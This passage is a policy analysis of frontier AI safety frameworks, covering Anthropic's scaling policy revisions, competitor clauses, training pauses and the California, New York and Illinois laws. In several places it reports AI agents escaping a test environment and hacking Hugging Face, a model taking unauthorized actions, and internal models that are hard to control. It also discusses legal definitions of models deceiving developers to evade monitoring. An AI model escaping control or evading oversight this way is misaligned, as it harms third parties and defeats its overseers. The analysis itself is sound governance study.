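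When a commitment is vague, nobody can say when a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues give the example of the White House promise on "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use chatbots. They recommend fitting future commitments to each company's role, because some made little sense for the companies that signed them. For example, firms that mostly don't develop models promised to guard model weights. The White House's 2024 voluntary commitments against sexual abuse imagery were more specific, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms.

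Supporters of voluntary commitments tolerate loose wording at an early stage. Wildeford argues that lawmakers find it hard to write good rules for a technology they barely understand, and that companies can try out a practice before a law makes it compulsory. As a warning, he cites America's environmental review law, which has delayed clean energy projects for years. Voluntary practice also makes it harder for companies to claim that a rule is impossible to follow. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

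Dan Hendrycks, then xAI's safety adviser, said at the time of the Seoul summit that the commitments would help lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". They largely did, as California's law and the European code both require the kind of framework companies promised at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute notes that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

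The laws can also have the same weaknesses as the frameworks. California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company that wrote only that it "may consider" a pause has committed to little that it could violate. The European code gives regulators more direct power, because signatories whose models pose systemic risks must submit frameworks that meet set criteria. Mistral has signed the code, so for any such model it would have to give a regulator the kind of document it had failed to publish after Seoul.

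## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework with a rule for halting the developer's own work. The company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026, it replaced the rule with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do, but it still delayed the training of its next model nine months later.

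### How the first policy worked

The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for more dangerous models, such as those that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Each level required protection against misuse, such as filters, and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic would test its models whenever their effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months.

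According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next AI Safety Level (ASL). In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. For example, if tests showed that the next model would reach ASL-3 and the stronger security needed four more months of work, Anthropic would have to wait four months before training the model.

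This rule had a trigger and a restart condition, which most later frameworks lack. But Anthropic itself ran the tests, decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one domain to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. Version 2.0 of the policy, published in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin. The breaches were small and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but it alone judged how serious they were, and it dealt with some of them by relaxing the rules.

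In its first policy, Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records the decision, but the company's web page on the update mentions only the looser commitment that replaced it.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, as a precaution, though it was not certain that its models had crossed the threshold. The company says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. In this case the rule led to stronger safeguards without a pause, as its designers had hoped.

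### The exception for competitors

Even version 1 of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. Anthropic would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, replaced this with a much broader exception in a footnote. The exception applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own required safeguards, because its models would add little to the total danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

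Version 1's exception was for something close to a war, while the version 2 footnote covered a situation that could easily arise in ordinary competition. But the executive summary described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so anyone who read only the summary would have thought the promise was firmer than it was. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, kept that description.

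### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will promote the industry recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own commitments is clearest for security. For models that could help expert teams make new kinds of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect weights roughly to Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for defending against well-resourced attackers such as state hackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures to more kinds of misuse, and to share policy recommendations with governments. For models that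 could automate AI research, it promises ambitious security research projects but no particular level of security.

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes its models' dangers and safeguards and explains why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must also approve it.

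The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". Some of these goals have produced results. In February 2026, for example, the company set a goal of finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it reached this goal in October, almost three months early.

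Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. When the policy came out, Anthropic judged that none of its models required such a review. Reviewers may publish their criticism but cannot stop a release. In a separate annual review, outsiders check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

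### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to the policy sets out three situations in which competitors' conduct determines what Anthropic will do:

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
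| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

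In the appendix, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind. Suppose Anthropic and four rivals are all about to finish highly capable models, and three of the rivals have excellent safeguards but the fourth does not. Anthropic would have no obligation to wait. A developer that pauses alone does worst in this situation, according to the payoff table in the first section.

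The two promises to delay also apply only to highly capable models, which the policy defines by their effect on AI research. A model could greatly help with biological weapons without meeting that definition, in which case Anthropic has promised certain safeguards but no delay. Under the earlier versions, reaching a biological threshold could also force a pause.

Uncertainty also makes a delay less likely, because both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors. According to the appendix, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and will then use its own judgement.

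### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite, and its policy page listed version 3.4 as the latest on December 2, 2026.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2 | Redefined the threshold for automated AI research; made explicit that Anthropic may pause in situations the appendix does not cover |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers; required regular briefings for it |
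| 3.3 | May 26 | Revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; refined the rules for analysing individual models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Narrowed the automated research threshold; guaranteed unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance; required Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions |

The promises to delay have kept the same wording, but the definition they depend on has changed. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) treated the research threshold as crossed if models became able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress reached double the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, with the prospect of speeding up further.

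Under version 3.4, the threshold cannot be crossed by the second route if overall progress is steady or slowing, no matter how much slower it would have been without AI. For example, it would not be crossed if AI's contribution to research only offset a chip shortage that would otherwise have halved the pace of progress. Anthropic reasons that such a balance could continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration. This is a reasonable reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also reduces the number of cases in which Anthropic would have to delay or submit to outside review.

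### The case for the change

Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing the promise is the collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while the others went on, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and more careful ones could no longer carry out safety research. The company acknowledges that the promise had not yet forced it to pause alone when it made the withdrawal.

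Roger Dearnaley made a similar argument with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Suppose a company thinks AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the company leads the race, and 60 percent if a rival does. If the company stops and a rival takes over, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that no rival would slow down in response. It also depends on how careful the company thinks it is, and every rival may think equally well of itself.

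Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the new version. Thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Stronger models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company, since RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

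An unconditional pause rule can also distort a company's tests, because the company has an incentive to find that its model hasn't crossed the threshold that would force it to stop. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the model's risks, not a pause, but higher thresholds required much more.

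Version 3.0 reduces this incentive, because Anthropic can now admit that a model is dangerous without having to stop. The promises to delay in the appendix still create the incentive, because they depend on Anthropic declaring its own model highly capable.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had promoted such policies before joining the company, defended the rewrite on different grounds. He saw the policies partly as a way to try out practices that governments could later require, which would work even if no company's commitment was ironclad. GovAI provides some evidence for this view, noting that company frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

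### Objections

The most direct objection is that Anthropic benefited from a promise it then withdrew. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, writes that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice Anthropic was known for. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, so that those companies would copy the practice. Anyone who joined because of the promise to pause cannot easily reverse that choice and has less reason to believe the company's next promise.

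Anthropic had clearly lost trust by November 2026, though the abandoned promise was only one possible cause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters to demand a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

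Critics also object that Anthropic has promised less security as its models have become more valuable to thieves. This began before version 3.0, in May 2025, when Anthropic removed attacks by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It explained that the dangers at that level came mainly from misuse by large numbers of users, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards.

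Anthropic also assesses itself in the new reports. Some critics reply to Karnofsky's defence that gathering information about a danger does not stop a company from proceeding, and they make the same complaint about Anthropic's rivals. Version 3.0 does include some protection against a dishonest report. Anthropic must investigate employees' reports of violations, protect the people who make them, and let former staff raise safety concerns in public. These measures make it harder to hide a breach of the policy but do little to prevent a risky decision that the policy allows.

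Finally, the change may encourage other companies to weaken their own policies, if Anthropic's example is as influential as it says. Anthropic credits its first policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. Some companies already had competitor clauses before version 3.0, so the timing does not show that they followed Anthropic in weakening their policies.

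### Other companies' competitor clauses

OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new terms it would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has really changed the risk, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework.

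Google DeepMind's framework also allows comparisons with rivals' models. Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison in its thresholds. Meta promises that if it cannot reduce the risk enough, it will stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes. If a rival's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and the promise might not apply.

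All of these clauses make one company's safeguards depend on another's. OpenAI's clause applies only if a rival has released a dangerous model, while Anthropic's version 3.0 can free Anthropic from its promise to delay when a rival is only about to develop one. However, Anthropic's appendix also requires it to match careful competitors, and OpenAI's clause has no such requirement.

### Restricting a release without stopping training

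In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, later found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

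Anthropic restricted the model's release but did not halt training. It had already built the model, its partners were using it, and it remained free to train stronger ones. The restriction gave defenders a head start on criminals who might soon have similar tools, but it did not address dangers that arise during training or inside the company. According to The Next Web, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry.

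### Halts under the companies' own rules

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a developer halting work under its own framework. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Its framework requires safeguards at that level during development as well as before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company therefore slowed work on Astra and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

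On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. So a threshold written in advance did affect a company's work, and OpenAI acted before it was certain the model had crossed it. But the halt was partial, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training after the agent incidents of July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI stopped some work for two weeks. OpenAI then introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and automatically pauses the model if they cannot resolve the alert in that time.

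In mid-August, Anthropic maintained that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, it disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for several weeks after the incidents. Outsiders learned of the pause only after most of the training had resumed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause covered only part of the company's training. The two statements are compatible because a company can pause without believing that its policy requires it.

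Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, called such pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, not "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Anthropic's largest known halt followed in November. Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. It could extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic undertook it "proactively". This fits the clarification in version 3.1 that the company may pause even when the appendix does not require it.

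Some coverage confused this training halt with two other restrictions that Amodei described. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. Those measures apply to existing models, whereas the pretraining delay postpones building the next one.

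The delay is some evidence against the view that no company can withstand stopping alone. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. But a company can bear a short delay with a planned end much more easily than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised.

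A pause is also difficult to verify. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would use the time for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside Anthropic with model access similar to employees'. They could perhaps settle the question if they are allowed to examine the company's training schedule and publish what they find.

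On November 24, six days before Amodei announced the delay, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed it was safe to release their strongest internal models. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

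Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's policy covers internal models. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public. It may keep using and training the model in the meantime.

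## California's law on safety frameworks (SB 53)

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, eight weeks before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine a developer that departs from its framework. The governor had earlier vetoed a much stricter bill. SB 53 lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, including whether to promise to stop work.

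### The vetoed bill, SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, passed the California legislature in August 2024. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and modified versions that cost at least another $10 million. It would also have imposed duties on auditors and required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

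Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure that it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. For the most serious violations, fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

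The shutdown requirement was one of the bill's most disputed parts. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Critics also argued that a fixed threshold might come to capture routine development while missing smaller models that reached dangerous abilities more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

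Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems, according to Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states*. He also warned that small models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at large ones could give the public a false sense of security. But the law he signed a year later also uses a computing threshold, and it applies its main duties only to companies with high revenue. The burden on large developers therefore explains the veto better than the objection about small models does.

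### How SB 53 took shape

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert study. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'" and took no position on any particular bill. Under these principles, developers would disclose how they managed risks, and others could check those disclosures. Wiener's new bill followed this approach, but amendments removed some of the provisions for outside checks before it passed.

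One draft of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would assess whether they had substantially complied with their own protocol and send a summary to the attorney general. The final law requires no audit, and developers need only describe how they "approach" a list of topics. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. OpenAI was among the companies that lobbied against the bill.

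SB 53 requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but it "does not prescribe any particular standards," as an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

### What the law requires

SB 53 has two tiers. Some duties apply to every developer that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold. Others apply only to large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. The text reproduced by AGORA contains these main duties:

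| Duty | Who must comply | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Before or at release |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
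| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

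The framework must address ten topics, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. The topics include the thresholds at which a model could pose such a risk, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. The developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

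A smaller developer's transparency report can be short, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and languages. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and describe how much outsiders were involved in the assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

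Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals mainly with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but it must not identify the developers, so the public may not learn which companies had incidents.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Enforcement depends heavily on employees because most evidence of a breach is inside the company. A developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

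Once an employee shows in court that their report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can also issue an injunction against the retaliation while the case continues.

The law's whistleblower protections are weak because they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier drafts protected employees in general, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. SB 1047 would have covered contractors as well.

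For example, an engineer who works on making training software faster might learn that colleagues had skipped a biological weapons test. If the company promised the test in its framework, California's general whistleblower law should protect the engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53. If it didn't, there may be no violation to report, and the engineer could warn of a serious danger without the protection that a member of the safety team would have.

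### Fines and who can seek them

Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under the law, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Developers can be fined for a missing or deficient document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow their own framework. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

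The law does not define what counts as a single violation, so a developer that uses a model for 30 days without a promised safeguard might have committed one violation or 30. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company the clause covers. If a developer thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught and fined, the expected penalty for one violation is at most $250,000. Skipping a slow test could easily save more than that, so reputational damage may deter a company more than the fine.

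### Why a precise framework carries more risk

SB 53 works mainly by letting developers write their own safety standards and letting the state punish departures from them. Legislators don't need to know which tests are best, and a developer can hardly complain that its own rule is impossible to follow. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less.

Suppose two large developers each release a model after one outside laboratory has tested it for ten days. The first developer promised in its framework that two laboratories would each test the model for at least 21 days, so it has broken its framework and could owe up to $1 million for each violation. The second promised "appropriate external testing", so it has probably complied.

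The first developer's transparency report makes its position worse, because an honest account of the outside testing gives the attorney general evidence of the breach and a misleading one is a further violation. Its lawyers would probably advise replacing "at least 21 days" with "sufficient time" before the next release. The law permits this if the developer publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and it sets no standard for how good the justification must be. For instance, the law did not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause.

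A framework can be vague, but it must address all ten topics, and a developer that also sells in Europe may need a more detailed one there. Within those limits, it is unclear what counts as a violation, as Stelling and colleagues warned. The first public dispute under SB 53 raised that problem within six weeks.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company had treated as "high" risk in cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signatories, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

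OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model. In that report, OpenAI wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had concluded from tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability.

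The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clearly worded and that OpenAI should have followed it or changed it before the release.

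A court would have to settle what the framework meant and whether the model lacked autonomy. A sincere reading of the framework might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If the clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework with a justification, and a sentence in a model's safety report might not meet that requirement.

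The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. A July article by Nolan (2026), on whether the models behind the Hugging Face attack had crossed OpenAI's highest risk threshold, discussed the dispute again but mentioned no ruling or fine. The allegation is therefore unproven. Outsiders such as The Midas Project can do little under the law beyond publishing their reading of a framework, because only the attorney general can sue to enforce it.

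### Why the July 2026 incident was not reportable

When OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state concluded that the incident did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reports. The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Kind of incident | How it applies to the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, causing death or injury | No reported theft of a frontier model's weights, and no reported injury |
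| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The closest match, but open to dispute |

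The fourth definition does not require any injury. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", but that exclusion might not apply to OpenAI's test, which was meant to measure hacking ability. It is harder to say whether breaking out of a test environment counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Someone could reasonably argue that it did, since autonomous cyberattacks are one of the dangers the law names. Under the state's narrower reading, a developer can lose control of its models, and the models can attack another company, without SB 53 requiring the developer to report it.

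The narrowness was partly deliberate. The first definition in the law's whistleblower part also includes unauthorised access that causes property damage, which the reporting part omits. A theft of weights that caused only property damage could therefore count as a critical safety incident when an employee reports it, but not under the company's own reporting duty.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for incidents such as break-ins, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports a less generous interpretation, that the rules could protect OpenAI's lead because it can absorb the cost of such safeguards more easily than smaller rivals.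 OpenAI may want both safety and a competitive advantage, and the proposal would fill a gap in the law either way. Wiener told Pho's outlet, Mission Local, that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

### Whether the law can stop a model

SB 53 gives no official the power to approve a model before release, halt its training or withdraw it from customers. A large developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model, but doesn't have to wait for anyone to review the report. The law provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers. It leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the state can still seek an injunction under those. In November 2026, the state sued OpenAI over the July incident.

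A developer can, however, commit to halting development in its own framework, and SB 53 then makes that commitment enforceable by a fine. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the "critical" level, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In July several safety experts told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached that level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed but noted that the threshold refers to unknown software flaws "of all severity levels". If the models had exploited only less severe flaws, OpenAI could argue that they had not reached the threshold.

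Even if the attorney general won such a case, the only penalty under SB 53 would be a fine, and OpenAI could keep training while the court considered the case. A $1 million fine may cost a company in a close race much less than a month's delay. The law also sets no conditions for restarting, so the developer would resume under whatever terms its framework contained.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was similarly weakened. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it required them to implement "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disasters that would kill more than 100 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A developer that fully followed its own protocol could still have broken this rule if its safeguards were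 inadequate.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. CSIS reports that the final version dropped whistleblower protection and mandatory outside evaluation. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, attributes the removal of the audit requirement to months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

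Illinois kept an audit requirement in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Leading developers must have independent auditors check every year whether they follow their frameworks. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires this. Much of the technology industry opposed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

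| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Whistleblower clauses | Yes | No | Yes, with stronger internal reporting duties |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Higher for repeat violations |

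Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois dates. All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

An annual audit makes a breach more likely to be discovered, which can deter a developer as effectively as a larger fine. In the earlier example, an auditor would soon notice that the first developer had used one laboratory instead of two. The auditor would have little to check in the second developer's case, because its framework promised only appropriate testing. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose their risks and leaves investors to judge them. Unlike investors, who can sell their shares if they dislike what a company discloses, people exposed to a dangerous model may have no way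 to avoid it.

John Bailey defends the states' shared approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against writing a particular biological test into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring an outside audit of whether a company ran the test it promised, since the audit can change whenever the company's framework does.

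### Decisions left to California's agencies

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. The law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. On this view, its modest fines matter less than whether the reports companies make under it contain useful information.

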